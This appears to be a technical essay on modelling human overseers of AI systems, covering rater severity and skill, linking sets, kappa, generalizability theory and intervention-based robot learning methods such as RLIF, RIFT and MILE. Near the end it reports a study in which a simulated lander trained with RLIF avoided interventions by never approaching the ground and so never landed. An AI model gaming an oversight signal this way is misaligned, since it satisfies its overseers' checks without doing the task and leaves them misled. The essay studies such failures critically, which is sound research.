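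The slope is how sharply the chance of intervening rises as badness passes the threshold, so an overseer with a low slope often intervenes on good cases and misses bad ones. For example, two overseers might both have a threshold of 0, but the skilled one has a slope of 2 and the other a slope of 0.5. On an action with a badness of −2, the skilled overseer intervenes 2% of the time and the other 27%. An analyst who assumed equal slopes would put their thresholds three logits apart and call the less skilled overseer much stricter. On an action with a badness of 2, the rates are 98% and 73%, and the same analyst would call the less skilled overseer more lenient. Since most of what a working AI system does is acceptable, unskilled overseers will tend to look strict, much as the less skilled radiologists diagnosed pneumonia more often.

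Supporters of Rasch's approach know about unequal slopes but leave them out so that comparisons between overseers don't depend on which cases they reviewed. In the hand estimation, the badness cancelled only because Mara and Jon had the same slope. With different slopes, it would have stayed in the ratio, and the comparison would have depended on the cases. *Rating the Raters* describes the Rasch tradition as committed to avoiding that dependence, and as requiring the data to fit the model rather than adjusting the model to the data. Winsteps likewise treats ratings that don't fit as a distorted picture of the quality being measured, though they may reveal something else important.

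On this view, an analyst who finds an erratic overseer should find out what is wrong with her verdicts instead of giving her a separate slope. The infit statistic can help identify such overseers. It is a weighted average of the squared gaps between a rater's actual scores and those the model predicts. Its expected value is 1, and higher values mean the scores vary more than the model predicts.

This policy suits an exam board, which can retrain an examiner or have someone else mark the scripts again. It suits a developer much less when the corrections are already logged and the overseers who made them have moved on. Leaving out every overseer who fits the model badly may remove much of the data, but if they are kept under the wrong model, their low skill would be counted as strictness. It makes more sense here to estimate each overseer's skill than to assume that all are equally skilled.

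The basic model also assumes that badness is a single quantity, that overseers judge independently, and that each person's severity is the same for every case. Sunkavalli found exceptions to the last assumption. On two of four sets of English essays, model judges were harsher toward better essays, compared with human raters. A third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Subtracting a single severity from a judge's scores can't correct for severity that varies with essay quality.

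### Models that let skill vary

In *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, Uto and Ueno multiply the right-hand side of the many-facet formula by two new parameters, one for the rater's consistency and one for how well the task separates good work from bad. In the yes/no form, a rater's consistency is the slope *a*. They tried the model on 34 university students who wrote four essays each and rated one another's. The raters' consistency ranged from 0.46 to 1.76, a nearly fourfold difference that the basic model has no parameter for.

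Uto and Ueno told ten other students to mark the same essays in particular ways. The model estimated severities of 0.77 and 0.81 for the two told to be strict, and −0.67 for the one told to be lenient. Three had to mark each essay after reading it for at most 15 seconds. Their estimated consistency was between 1.16 and 1.34, higher than most of the original markers', although Uto and Ueno had expected them to be inconsistent.

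To test whether the extra parameters helped, Uto and Ueno repeatedly drew five of each student's marks at random and checked how closely the resulting ability estimates agreed across draws. The average correlation was 0.65 for their model, 0.62 for a many-facet model with rater-specific category thresholds and 0.60 for simple averages. This modest gain may be overstated, because they estimated the raters' parameters from the full data, including the marks they drew.

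Estimating a rater's consistency (her slope) takes far more data than estimating her severity. In simulations with five raters who each gave 90 scores on a five-point scale, the typical error was 0.09 for severity and 0.39 for consistency. With 500 scores each, the errors were 0.08 and 0.13. Yes/no verdicts carry less information than five-point scores, so a developer with only refusals would need even longer records. Extra parameters improve the estimates only if the better fit outweighs the error added by estimating more unknowns from the same data.

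The hierarchical rater model, which dates from 2002, has two levels. At the lower level, each piece of work has an unobserved ideal score, and a rater's scores for that work follow a bell curve. The rater's bias is how far the centre of the curve lies from the ideal score, and her variability is how wide the curve is. At the upper level, an ordinary test model relates the ideal scores to the ability of whoever produced the work.

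The two levels matter when the aim is to judge an AI system rather than a single output. Suppose ten examiners read the same essay. If the quality term in a many-facet model stands for the writer's ability, the model treats the ten marks as ten separate pieces of evidence about the writer, so with enough examiners, the analyst would seem to know the writer's ability exactly from one essay. In the hierarchical model, more examiners only make the estimate of that essay's ideal score more precise, and the analyst needs more essays to learn about the writer. Similarly, ten people reviewing one action by a coding agent can settle whether that action was bad, but learn little about how the agent usually behaves.

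Uto and Ueno object that each new piece of work adds an ideal score to estimate, which makes accurate estimates harder to get. Separating a rater's bias and variability from the ideal score also requires several raters to score many of the same pieces.

In 2011, DeCarlo, Kim and Johnson used signal detection theory for the lower level of the hierarchical rater model. For each rater, one parameter measures how far apart neighbouring categories appear to her, and others give her cut-offs between them. With only two categories, these are the usual *d′* and cut-off, but they can be estimated without knowing which cases were bad.

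Estimating severity without knowing which cases are bad requires more verdicts per case. Suppose two overseers judge every case and their errors are independent. The shares of the four possible pairs of verdicts add up to 100%, so the data provide only three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns: the share of bad cases, plus a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each overseer. With three overseers, the data provide seven numbers for seven unknowns. Two overseers were enough to compare Mara's and Jon's thresholds when we assumed equal skill, but estimating each person's skill from yes/no verdicts alone takes at least three.

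*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) presents a more elaborate model, which combines rater-specific slopes with a separate bias of each rater toward each person rated. It also addresses the problem of counting many marks for one piece of work as independent evidence. Such a model can describe a panel that scores the same work on many criteria, but it is hard to see how it could be fitted to a log in which one programmer refuses one action at a time.

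### Fifteen raters and nineteen summarisers

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish asked whether adjusting for raters changes a comparison between AI systems. They reanalysed ratings from OpenAI's 2020 research on using human feedback to train models to summarise text. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The 6,312 ratings cover 19 systems, counting two baselines (summaries written by people and the first three sentences of each article).

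T5, a large model trained to imitate examples, had the highest raw mean score of the AI models. A model trained on summaries of the same kind of news article came second, and one trained with human feedback came third. After adjusting for rater severity, two human-feedback models ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that the raw scores misrepresented the systems because lenient raters had scored some and harsh raters had scored others. Raters 4, 10 and 12 tended to be severe, and Raters 2, 6 and 8 lenient. Rater 10 stood out for combining high severity with very widely spaced category thresholds, and was one of the raters who scored the larger of the two top-ranked models.

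The new ranking is less secure than this account suggests because the team fitted the model to each system separately. They could not estimate a version with the system as a facet. Each fit has its own zero point, and the method does not guarantee that the 19 zeros coincide. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish do not say how they set them. A common convention is to set the raters' average severity to zero, as Eckes did, but he analysed all the candidates for each part of the exam together.

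Under that convention, separate fits can preserve the error they are meant to remove. For example, suppose three raters have severities of −1, 0 and 1, and two systems are equally good. The lenient and middle raters score the first system, and the middle and severe raters score the second. If each fit sets its raters' average severity to zero, the middle rater's severity is estimated as 0.5 in the first fit and −0.5 in the second. The first system then appears one logit better than the second.

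The separate fits would share a common zero if the same raters had scored every system in the same proportions. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish report that most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, which is some evidence that they did. But a harsh rater would then lower the scores of all 19 systems about equally, so differences in severity couldn't explain much of the change in ranking. Severity could explain it if the raters differed from system to system, but then the fits would lack a common zero. The data probably fall between these two cases, since 6,312 ratings across 639 articles average fewer than ten per article, and many articles therefore can't have had all 19 summaries rated.

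Part of the reordering happened even without adjusting for raters. When the team fitted a simpler model with no rater terms, again one system at a time, the larger human-feedback model moved from third place to second.

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish's treatment of centrality also needs a correction. They first write that raters who avoid the ends of the scale have closely spaced category thresholds. A few sentences later, they treat a large standard deviation of the thresholds, which implies wide spacing, as a sign of centrality. The second statement is the standard one. Eckes and Jin (2021), whom they cite for the index, explain in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment* that a central rater puts a wide range of work into the middle categories, which pushes the lower thresholds down and the upper ones up. Calling Rater 10 central therefore fits the standard interpretation.

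It is harder to tell how central Rater 10 was, because random error in the estimated thresholds also increases their standard deviation, and many of the estimates for single systems came from small samples. This could affect the ranking, because the model treats a top score as stronger evidence of quality when the rater's upper thresholds are high. If error made Rater 10's upper thresholds look higher than they were, the systems this rater scored highly received too much credit.

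Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fairly describe their results as a proof of concept, not a definitive analysis. The raters differed and the ranking changed with the method of analysis, which is a good reason not to rely on raw means. But the results don't establish that the human-feedback models wrote the best summaries.

A single analysis of all 19 systems would be a better test. The version with a system facet may have failed because each summary belongs to only one system. Adding one logit to a system's quality and subtracting one from each of its summaries leaves every prediction unchanged, so no data could determine both. The analyst can instead leave out the system term, fit one model with a single severity for each rater, and then average the estimated quality of each system's summaries. All the systems would then share a zero point if the raters had scored enough of the same summaries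 for their severities to be compared, but only 371 summaries had scores from two or more raters.

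## Shared cases: comparing overseers and measuring reliability

A rater model can put overseers on one scale only if they have judged some of the same cases. In the separate fits by Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, each system had on average only about 20 summaries with two or more raters, and these had to connect up to 15 raters. If each shared summary joins two raters, connecting 15 raters takes at least 14 shared summaries.

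### Overseers with no case in common

Suppose that instead of reviewing the same 100 actions, Mara had reviewed only agent C and intervened on 50% of its actions, while Jon had reviewed only agent D and intervened on 35%. These records would fit two explanations equally well. If both overseers have a threshold of 0, then C's actions have a badness of 0 and D's have a badness of −0.62, so C is worse. If Mara's threshold is instead −1, then C's actions also have a badness of −1, and C is better, since Jon's threshold and D's badness are unchanged.

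The predictions depend only on the difference between badness and threshold, so if Mara and Jon shared no cases, we could add any constant to Mara's threshold and to the badness of every case she reviewed without changing any probability. Collecting more actions from each agent would not remove this ambiguity. A shared case would, because shifting its badness along with Mara's threshold would change the predicted chance that Jon intervenes on it, and his verdicts are evidence against that change.

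*Subset connectedness*, a page in Winsteps' manual for its rater-model software, calls such groups disconnected subsets, for which no unique set of estimates exists. One remedy it lists is to invent observations for the missing combinations and give each a tiny weight, such as 0.01. The program then produces a single set of estimates, but the comparison between the groups depends on the invented data.

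Even when every case gets several verdicts, the overseers may not all be linked by shared cases. If one team of three always reviews agent C and another team always reviews agent D, each case has three verdicts, but the two teams can't be compared. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five annotators per output and add that the annotators must also overlap across outputs.

### Chains and common sets

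Two overseers who share no cases can still be compared through other overseers. If A shares cases with B, B with C, and C with D, all four can be placed on one scale. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, used such chains to compare 1,259 examiners, who gave 142,030 marks over nine sittings of a British clinical exam for doctors. Two examiners watched each encounter with a patient and marked it independently. Examiners at different centres might never meet, but a single examiner who worked at both centres would connect the two groups.

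Connections like these are easily lost when a dataset is split. All nine sittings together formed one network, as did each of the three sets of three sittings that the team tried. The first and ninth sittings were also connected to each other, but the eighth and ninth together formed 19 separate groups. The data from just one of the exam's seven assessments were also disconnected. An analyst who splits a connected dataset by month, product or type of task should therefore check that each part is still connected.

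Long chains are also imprecise, because the errors of their links add up. The gap between Mara and Jon, estimated from their 40 disagreements, is 1.10 logits, plus or minus 0.72. If two overseers were connected by three links of that precision, the margin would be 1.24.

The alternative is a linking set, a group of cases that every overseer judges. DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, found that when only some examinees get a second rating, errors are smallest if all raters score the same linking examinees. Giving every examinee two raters was even more precise, but it requires twice as many ratings as giving each examinee one.

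The linking set can be small if the aim is only to establish a connection. In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, Myford (2000) had all the raters in a scoring session for a spoken English test judge six benchmark tapes on top of their normal work. Every subset of tapes she tried was enough to put all raters and examinees on one scale. Estimating each rater's severity well takes a larger set. In the simulations in Wind and Jones's (2018) *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, shrinking the linking set barely affected the estimates for examinees and tasks but affected those for raters somewhat more. A developer therefore needs less overlap to measure how good an AI system is than to measure how strict each overseer is.

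Researchers disagree about which cases make the best links. *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation* (Casabianca, Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) recommends a large set that covers the full range of scores. Myford's most stable links came from the highest-scoring tapes and her least stable from the lowest-scoring ones. *Exploring the Influence of Range Restrictions on Connectivity in Sparse Assessment Networks* (Wind and Jones, 2018) found that a mismatch in range between the linking cases and the ordinary ones had no systematic effect on precision.

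Under a logistic model, the information a yes/no verdict gives about an overseer's threshold is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of an intervention. This is 0.25 for a case right at the threshold and 0.045 for one three logits away, so one borderline case gives as much information as between five and six obvious ones. Most actions by a working coding agent are obviously fine, so a linking set drawn at random from its actions would waste most of the overseers' time.

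The shared set should include actions the first reviewer allowed as well as ones they refused. Companies often send only flagged outputs to a second reviewer. Suppose Jon re-reviews only the actions that Mara refused. Every disagreement will then be one where she intervened and he didn't, because the actions she allowed never enter the sample. The comparison would make her look much stricter than Jon even if their thresholds were the same.

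Programmers who each oversee an agent on their own work share no cases, so the developer has to create the overlap afterwards by showing logged requests to other people. Someone reading a log may be more or less patient than someone waiting for the agent to finish, so the resulting thresholds strictly apply only to reading logs.

A language model that judges every case may not be a reliable common link between overseers. Casabianca and colleagues found that scores from automated essay-scoring engines did not connect human raters adequately, though those engines were older than today's model judges, so the result may not carry over. The link also requires the model to be equally strict with every kind of case, and Sunkavalli's model judges were harsher toward better essays on some datasets. If Mara reviews mostly good work and Jon mostly bad, a model with that bias would distort the comparison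 between them.

### What random assignment can replace

If cases are assigned at random, overseers who share no cases still receive similar ones on average, so a large difference in their intervention rates must come from the overseers. McManus and colleagues recount an example from 1974 in which one examiner, "X", helped examine 367 of 2,269 candidates. Of those candidates, 46.3% passed, compared with 66.0% of the rest. The gap is about seven times its standard error, so if the allocation was effectively random, as the original researchers assumed, X did not just get weaker candidates by chance. X also had to agree each mark with a colleague, so X's own judgments may have been stricter than the agreed marks.

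Random assignment shows which overseer is stricter, but it does not directly give the distance between their thresholds. Suppose two overseers have thresholds of −1 and 1, and case badness is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. They will intervene on about 65% and 35% of their cases. Converting those rates to logits gives a gap of about 1.2, although the true gap is 2. The estimate is too small because many cases lie far from both thresholds, where the two overseers would nearly always do the same thing. To recover the true gap, the analyst has to assume how widely badness varies. Shared cases make that assumption unnecessary because the overseers are compared within each case.

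Group anchoring builds the assumption of similar caseloads into a rater model by fixing the average quality of each group of cases in advance. *Group Anchoring in Rater‐Mediated Assessments with Sparse Designs and Rater Effects* (2026) tests it in simulations and on 13 raters' scores for 75 high-school musical performances. The estimates for students were about as good as those from partly connected designs, but the estimates for raters were less stable. If the groups differ in average quality, for example because the most cautious programmer also has the riskiest project, group anchoring attributes the difference to the overseers.

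### Leniency that the whole pool shares

Even when all overseers review the same cases, their decisions only show who is stricter than whom. If every overseer in a pool became half a logit more lenient, the gaps between them would stay the same, but the intervention rate would fall. A model that sets the average threshold to zero would then estimate that the AI system had improved by half a logit. A pool that shares no cases with anyone outside it has the same problem as Mara when she shares no cases with Jon.

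Anchor cases provide an outside reference because their verdicts don't depend on the pool. Suppose a company replaces its review contractor and wants to know if the new reviewers are more lenient. It mixes 200 anchor cases into the work of both pools, each about half a logit above the old pool's average threshold. The old reviewers should intervene on about 124 of the 200. If the new ones are half a logit more lenient, they should intervene on about 100. That difference is about two and a half times its standard error, so 200 anchor cases are just enough to detect a shift of that size. Without them, the company would probably have attributed the drop in interventions to an improvement in the AI system.

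However, whoever settled the verdicts also has a threshold. If the company's own experts chose the anchors and are lenient, a pool that agrees with them perfectly will be equally lenient. Anchor cases hold overseers to a stated standard, but someone still has to defend that standard on other grounds.

### Agreement and kappa

Many developers report how often their overseers agree instead of fitting a rater model. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two overseers give the same verdict. This figure is almost always high when interventions are rare. An overseer who pays no attention and never intervenes will agree 98% of the time with a colleague who intervenes on 2% of cases.

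Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two overseers would agree if each kept their own intervention rate but chose cases at random. Kappa is 0 when they agree no more often than that, as with the sleeping overseer, and 1 when they agree on every case.

Now suppose overseer A intervenes on 2% of 1,000 cases and overseer B on 6%, and B intervenes on every case that A does. They give the same verdict on 96% of cases. Chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.06 + 0.98 × 0.94, or 92.24%, so

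*κ* = (0.9600 − 0.9224) / (1 − 0.9224) = 0.48

A and B's kappa of 0.48 is the highest possible with intervention rates of 2% and 6%, though researchers often describe such a value as moderate agreement. Nothing in these verdicts suggests that A and B disagree about which cases are worse. We could rank all 1,000 cases from best to worst and reproduce every verdict with two cut-offs, B's lower than A's.

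Compare them with C and D, who each intervene on 4% of the same cases but choose the same ones only half the time:

| | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Both intervene | 20 | 20 |
| Only the first intervenes | 0 | 20 |
| Only the second intervenes | 40 | 20 |
| Neither intervenes | 940 | 940 |
| Percentage agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Kappa | 0.48 | 0.48 |

A and B differ only in strictness, while C and D are equally strict but disagree about which cases deserve an intervention. Both pairs have the same percentage agreement and kappa, although a developer might want to handle the two kinds of disagreement quite differently. The two middle rows of counts show the difference, so anyone who reports kappa should report those as well.

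The method that gave the gap between Mara and Jon fails for A and B because it divides one kind of disagreement by the other, and 40 divided by 0 is infinite. Winsteps gives a sufficient condition for unique estimates, which is that each of the two must come out higher than the other at least once, and A and B don't meet it. We can still put a lower limit on the gap. If fewer than 93% of disagreements tended to go B's way, 40 out of 40 would happen less than 5% of the time, and odds of 93 to 7 correspond to about 2.6 logits. The raw rates of 2% and 6% are only 1.1 logits apart, for the same reason that the rates under random assignment understated the gap.

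Kappa also depends on how common interventions are. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, 52 of them "yes" and one "no", and kappa was 0.18. When the same number of agreements was split into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", kappa rose to 0.77. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* adds that this effect can come from the cases or from an evaluator who favours one answer. A developer may therefore find a lower kappa for a safe coding agent than for a reckless one only because overseers have less to object to in the safe agent's work.

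For scores on a scale, a weighted version of kappa counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used weights that grow as the square of the difference and found values from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy on the 371 summaries with two or more raters. They attribute the low values to skewed ratings, since most raters gave many 7s and few low scores.

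Skew probably explains only part of the low kappas, because the raters also disagreed substantially about factual accuracy, meaning whether a summary matches its article. They gave the same score 68.5% of the time, but 22.6% of the pairs were two or more points apart on a seven-point scale. The kappas alone don't show how much of this disagreement comes from the harsh and lenient raters that the model identified.

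### Reliability as a share of variance

The intraclass correlation addresses that problem by splitting up the variation in scores. In *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark define it as the variance that comes from the cases, divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. It has several versions because researchers count different things as error.

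Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, divides the variation in scores among its sources. If every overseer scores every case, each score is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the case, an effect of the overseer and a remainder. The remainder combines the overseer's particular reaction to that case with random error, and the two can't be separated when each overseer scores each case only once. A generalizability study estimates the variance of each part. A decision study then uses those variances to predict how reliable a different design would be.

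Write *V* for a variance and *k* for the number of overseers whose scores are averaged for each case. The two main coefficients are

relative = *V*(case) / [*V*(case) + *V*(remainder)/*k*]

absolute = *V*(case) / [*V*(case) + (*V*(overseer) + *V*(remainder))/*k*]

The relative coefficient leaves the overseers' strictness out of the error. If the same overseers score every case, a strict one lowers all the scores equally and the ranking doesn't change. The absolute coefficient counts strictness as error because it changes the score itself, which matters if, for example, the developer blocks every answer that scores below 3.

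Suppose the variance is 1.0 for cases, 0.5 for overseers and 1.5 for the remainder. In a fully crossed design, where all the overseers score all the cases, the coefficients are:

| Overseers per case | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

If each case has a different overseer, the absolute formula applies even when the developer only wants to rank the cases. A case may rank low because it was bad or because its overseer was strict, and the developer can't tell from such data how much each contributes. As ten Hove and colleagues point out, the variance due to overseers can't be separated from the remaining variance when every case has its own overseers. The developer would estimate a reliability of 0.33 without knowing whether adjusting for strictness could raise it.

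Many oversight logs are in between, with some overseers who recur and overlap in no particular pattern. *Ill-structured measurement designs in organizational research* proposes a coefficient for such data that counts more of the variance between overseers as error when fewer of them overlap. In simulations, it was at least as precise as the usual coefficients under every condition. For yes/no verdicts from incomplete designs, Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark, in *How to estimate ICCs for interrater reliability from incomplete designs*, recommend Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation-based estimation method, because it is more accurate, though slower.

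The variances also show how much adjusting for strictness could help. With one overseer per case, a perfect adjustment would remove the 0.5 variance from strictness and raise reliability from 0.33 to 0.40. Adding a second overseer instead, with no adjustment, would raise it to 0.50. The second overseer helps more because most of the error in this example comes from how overseers react to particular cases, which adjusting for their thresholds doesn't correct.

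The method can handle more than two sources of variation. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) analyses ratings that vary by patient, model, prompt template, answer format and view of the data, which gives 31 effects and interactions. However, a variance describes the pool of overseers rather than any one member. *Does Sparseness Matter?* (Wind, Jones and Grajeda, 2023) compared generalizability theory with the many-facet Rasch model on simulated data with few raters per examinee. Both gave useful information about the quality of the ratings, but the Rasch model showed centrality and bias more readily.

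### More cases or more overseers per case

A developer who can collect 1,000 verdicts could get one verdict on each of 1,000 cases, or verdicts from ten overseers on each of 100. The better choice depends on what the verdicts are for. If the goal is to judge particular answers, the table of coefficients shows how much each extra overseer helps. To estimate how well a system behaves on average, the developer needs many cases and many overseers, but not necessarily many overseers per case.

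With the same variances as before, if the overseers share the work equally, the variance of a system's average score is roughly

1.0/(cases) + 0.5/(overseers) + 1.5/(verdicts)

Adding overseers reduces the standard error more than adding cases does here. With two overseers and 1,000 cases, each given one verdict, the standard error is 0.50. Ten times as many cases would leave it at 0.50, because nearly all of the error comes from having only two overseers. With 20 overseers and 1,000 cases, it falls to 0.17. If the 20 overseers instead gave five verdicts on each of 200 cases, it would be 0.18.

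If the same overseers judge two systems in equal proportions, their strictness affects both averages equally and drops out of the comparison. The developer should then spend the rest of the budget on cases. *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* provides real variances to try this on. Crowdworkers rated how creatively people answered two kinds of task, with three raters and two tasks of each kind. On tasks about imagined consequences, the variance between raters was about five times the variance between the people they rated. If the people stand for AI systems and the tasks for cases, the study's variances give these results:

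| Design | Verdicts per person | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 raters, 2 tasks (as in the study) | 6 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| 3 raters, 10 tasks | 30 | 0.80 | 0.34 |
| 15 raters, 2 tasks | 30 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

The designs in the last two rows take the same effort. Ten tasks are much better than fifteen raters if the same raters judge everyone, but fifteen raters are better if the actual scores matter or if different people get different raters, although a reliability of 0.49 is still poor.

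In the clinical exam, using many examiners limited the effect of their differences in strictness. McManus and colleagues attribute 12% of the systematic variation in single marks to the examiners. But ten examiners contributed to each candidate's total, and adjusting for their strictness would have changed the result for only 4.1% of candidates.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI evaluation, seems at first to favour more raters per case. It simulated comparisons between two models. Model A's responses to each item came from the same distribution as the human responses, and model B's came from a noisier version of it. The study then looked for the smallest total number of ratings that would reliably show A to be better, and for the best number of ratings per item within that total. The simulations were based on five sets of real human judgements and scored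 the models on several measures, including accuracy and total variation. Accuracy compares a model's most common response with the most common human response. Total variation compares the full spread of responses, so it distinguishes an item that six people in ten find toxic from one that nine in ten do.

| Data | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: per item |
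|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive language | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

For accuracy, one or two ratings per item were best on four of the five. For total variation, the best number was always at least 40. Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) find in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common measures.

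That advice is reasonable for a developer who wants to know how divided people are, but it is easy to take too far. A thousand ratings at 120 per item cover only about eight comments, and 250 ratings at 240 per item cover a single tweet. The simulation can work with so few items because it makes model B worse in the same way on every item. Real systems tend to fail on some kinds of request and not others, and eight comments would miss most of those kinds. The best number of ratings per item also depends on the statistical test. For toxic comments, the same thousand ratings gave the smallest *p*-value at 120 per item but the narrowest confidence interval at five. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test other kinds of noise or check their results on newly collected data.

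The simulated raters also have no identities. Each rating is a fresh draw from the item's distribution, so no rater is consistently strict, and a developer can't use the results to estimate how much overlap is needed to compare overseers. Collecting one rating per item may be best for accuracy, but it leaves overseers with no shared cases.

A small pilot can answer much of this before the developer spends the main budget. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a pilot in which every judge scores the same items. The recommendation is for evaluations that use language models as judges, but the method works the same way with people. If six overseers judge the same 100 cases, the developer can estimate the three variances and calculate whether more cases or more overseers would reduce the error faster. Those 100 cases can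 then serve as the linking set, and overseers who join later can judge them too.

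## What an overseer's silence tells a learning system

When Jon allowed 30 actions that Mara refused, his approvals counted as much as her refusals because both had to give a verdict on every action. An operator watching a robot doesn't judge each step, but either takes over or stays silent. A robot that updates its movements 30 times a second produces 1,800 steps a minute, and the operator is silent for most of them. Operators were silent for about four in five of the steps that Teegavarapu and colleagues logged. A developer has to decide how to treat these steps, and leaving them out is one of the options.

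### Imitating a takeover or penalising what led to it

HG-DAgger leaves out the steps where the overseer did not intervene. It addresses a weakness of robots that only imitate demonstrations. Their small errors lead them into situations that the demonstrations never covered, where they make larger errors. When the human intervenes in those situations, HG-DAgger adds the human's actions to the training examples, assuming they are close to the best available.

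A lenient operator can't mislead HG-DAgger by staying silent, but her examples start later than a stricter operator's. If she grabs the wheel just before a crash, the car learns to brake in an emergency but not to stay in its lane. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes this as learning to correct mistakes instead of avoiding them.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) used the timing of the takeover instead. It gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy to collect more reward, which here means causing fewer takeovers. The operator needs to be good at noticing when the task is going wrong, but not at doing it. In the main simulations, an artificial expert usually stepped in when the robot's action was worse than a reference action by more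 than a fixed gap. A smaller gap made the expert stricter.

Under RLIF, a silent step earns 0 whether the robot did well or the operator tolerated poor behavior. Pronovost and colleagues showed how this can go wrong by training a simulated spacecraft to land, with an overseer program that intervened only when the craft descended too fast near the ground. With RLIF, the craft avoided interventions by staying away from the ground, so it didn't land. They also varied how bad an action had to be before the program intervened. RLIF did well with strict settings and worse with lenient ones.

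Their own method, RIFT, adds a penalty for departing from the policy the robot started with. Where nobody intervenes, the robot keeps doing roughly what it did before, so silence means only that there is no reason to change. When every intervention came 32 steps late, RLIF's success rate fell from 62% to 1%, while RIFT's stayed at 99%. RIFT needs a useful starting policy, though. When the team gave it a starting policy that contained no information beyond the interventions, the success rate stayed at about 50%. All the overseers were programs, and no experiment had strict and lenient overseers supervising the same robot.

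### MILE and the constant *c*

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, treat silence as evidence and model the decision behind it. Suppose a robot arm is moving quickly toward a glass jar at the edge of a counter. The human predicts what the robot will do, compares that with what she would do, and takes over if the difference is large enough. If the jar is plastic, less is at stake and she is more likely to leave the robot alone. She has to decide before the robot acts, so she compares her own action with what she *expects* from the robot. For a given action that she would take, the model is

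chance of takeover = Φ(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − E[*Q*(*s*, *a′*)] − *c*)

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is the overseer's action and *a′* is an action the robot might take. *Q* measures how well the task should go after an action, and E averages over the actions she thinks the robot might choose. The difference between the two *Q* terms is the gain from her taking over. The constant *c* is how much effort it takes her to intervene. Φ is the normal curve from signal detection theory.

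The chance of a takeover is 50% when the gain equals *c*, 84% when it is one unit higher and 16% when it is one unit lower. So *c* is a threshold for gain, as *t* is for badness. But an operator with an awkward controller can have the same *c* as one who doesn't mind a few broken jars, so *c* alone doesn't distinguish effort from tolerance.

The robot doesn't know *Q*, so Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the human chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^*Q*. The difference in *Q* between two actions then equals the difference in their log probabilities. This lets them replace *Q* with a neural network that predicts the human's actions and also serves as the robot's new policy. A second network represents what the human expects the robot to do. Training adjusts both networks to predict, at every step, whether the human takes over, so a silence lowers the estimated gain. It also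 adjusts the policy to match what she does when she takes over.

Training does not adjust *c*. Korkmaz and Bıyık set it by hand for each task, together with a spread that controls how gradually the chance of a takeover rises:

| Task | *c* | Spread | *c* ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 3 | 1 | 3.00 |
| Pressing a button | 150 | 200 | 0.75 |
| Opening a drawer | 60 | 75 | 0.80 |
| Inserting a peg (simulated) | 75 | 175 | 0.43 |
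| Inserting a block (physical arm) | 70 | 100 | 0.70 |

They explain that the raw values differ so much because the logarithms vary in scale between tasks. In the simulations, they also tuned *c* to keep human control below 30% of the run. These are sensible engineering choices, but they give every operator on a task the same threshold.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model on ten people, aged 20 to 28, who supervised a physical robot arm as it tried to push an eight-sided block through the matching hole in a box. Nobody told the participants how often to intervene, and their intervention rate was around 30 to 40%. MILE predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than a rule that always predicted silence, which would have been right 60 to 70% of the time.

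The study supports modelling the decision to intervene, but it can't show whether one *c* suits everyone, because it had ten participants and one task and reports its results as averages. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model considers only the current situation and assumes that the human can accurately predict what the robot will do. The first assumption fails for an operator who waits to see if the robot recovers, and the second fails for someone new to the robot. Their simulations are a weaker test of the model, because the simulated humans intervened according to MILE's own formula.

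### What goes wrong when people share one constant

Suppose Mara has *c* = 0, Jon has *c* = 2 and the spread is 1. If the gain from taking the human's action instead of the robot's is 1, the chance of silence is 1 − Φ(1 − *c*), which is 0.16 for Mara and 0.84 for Jon.

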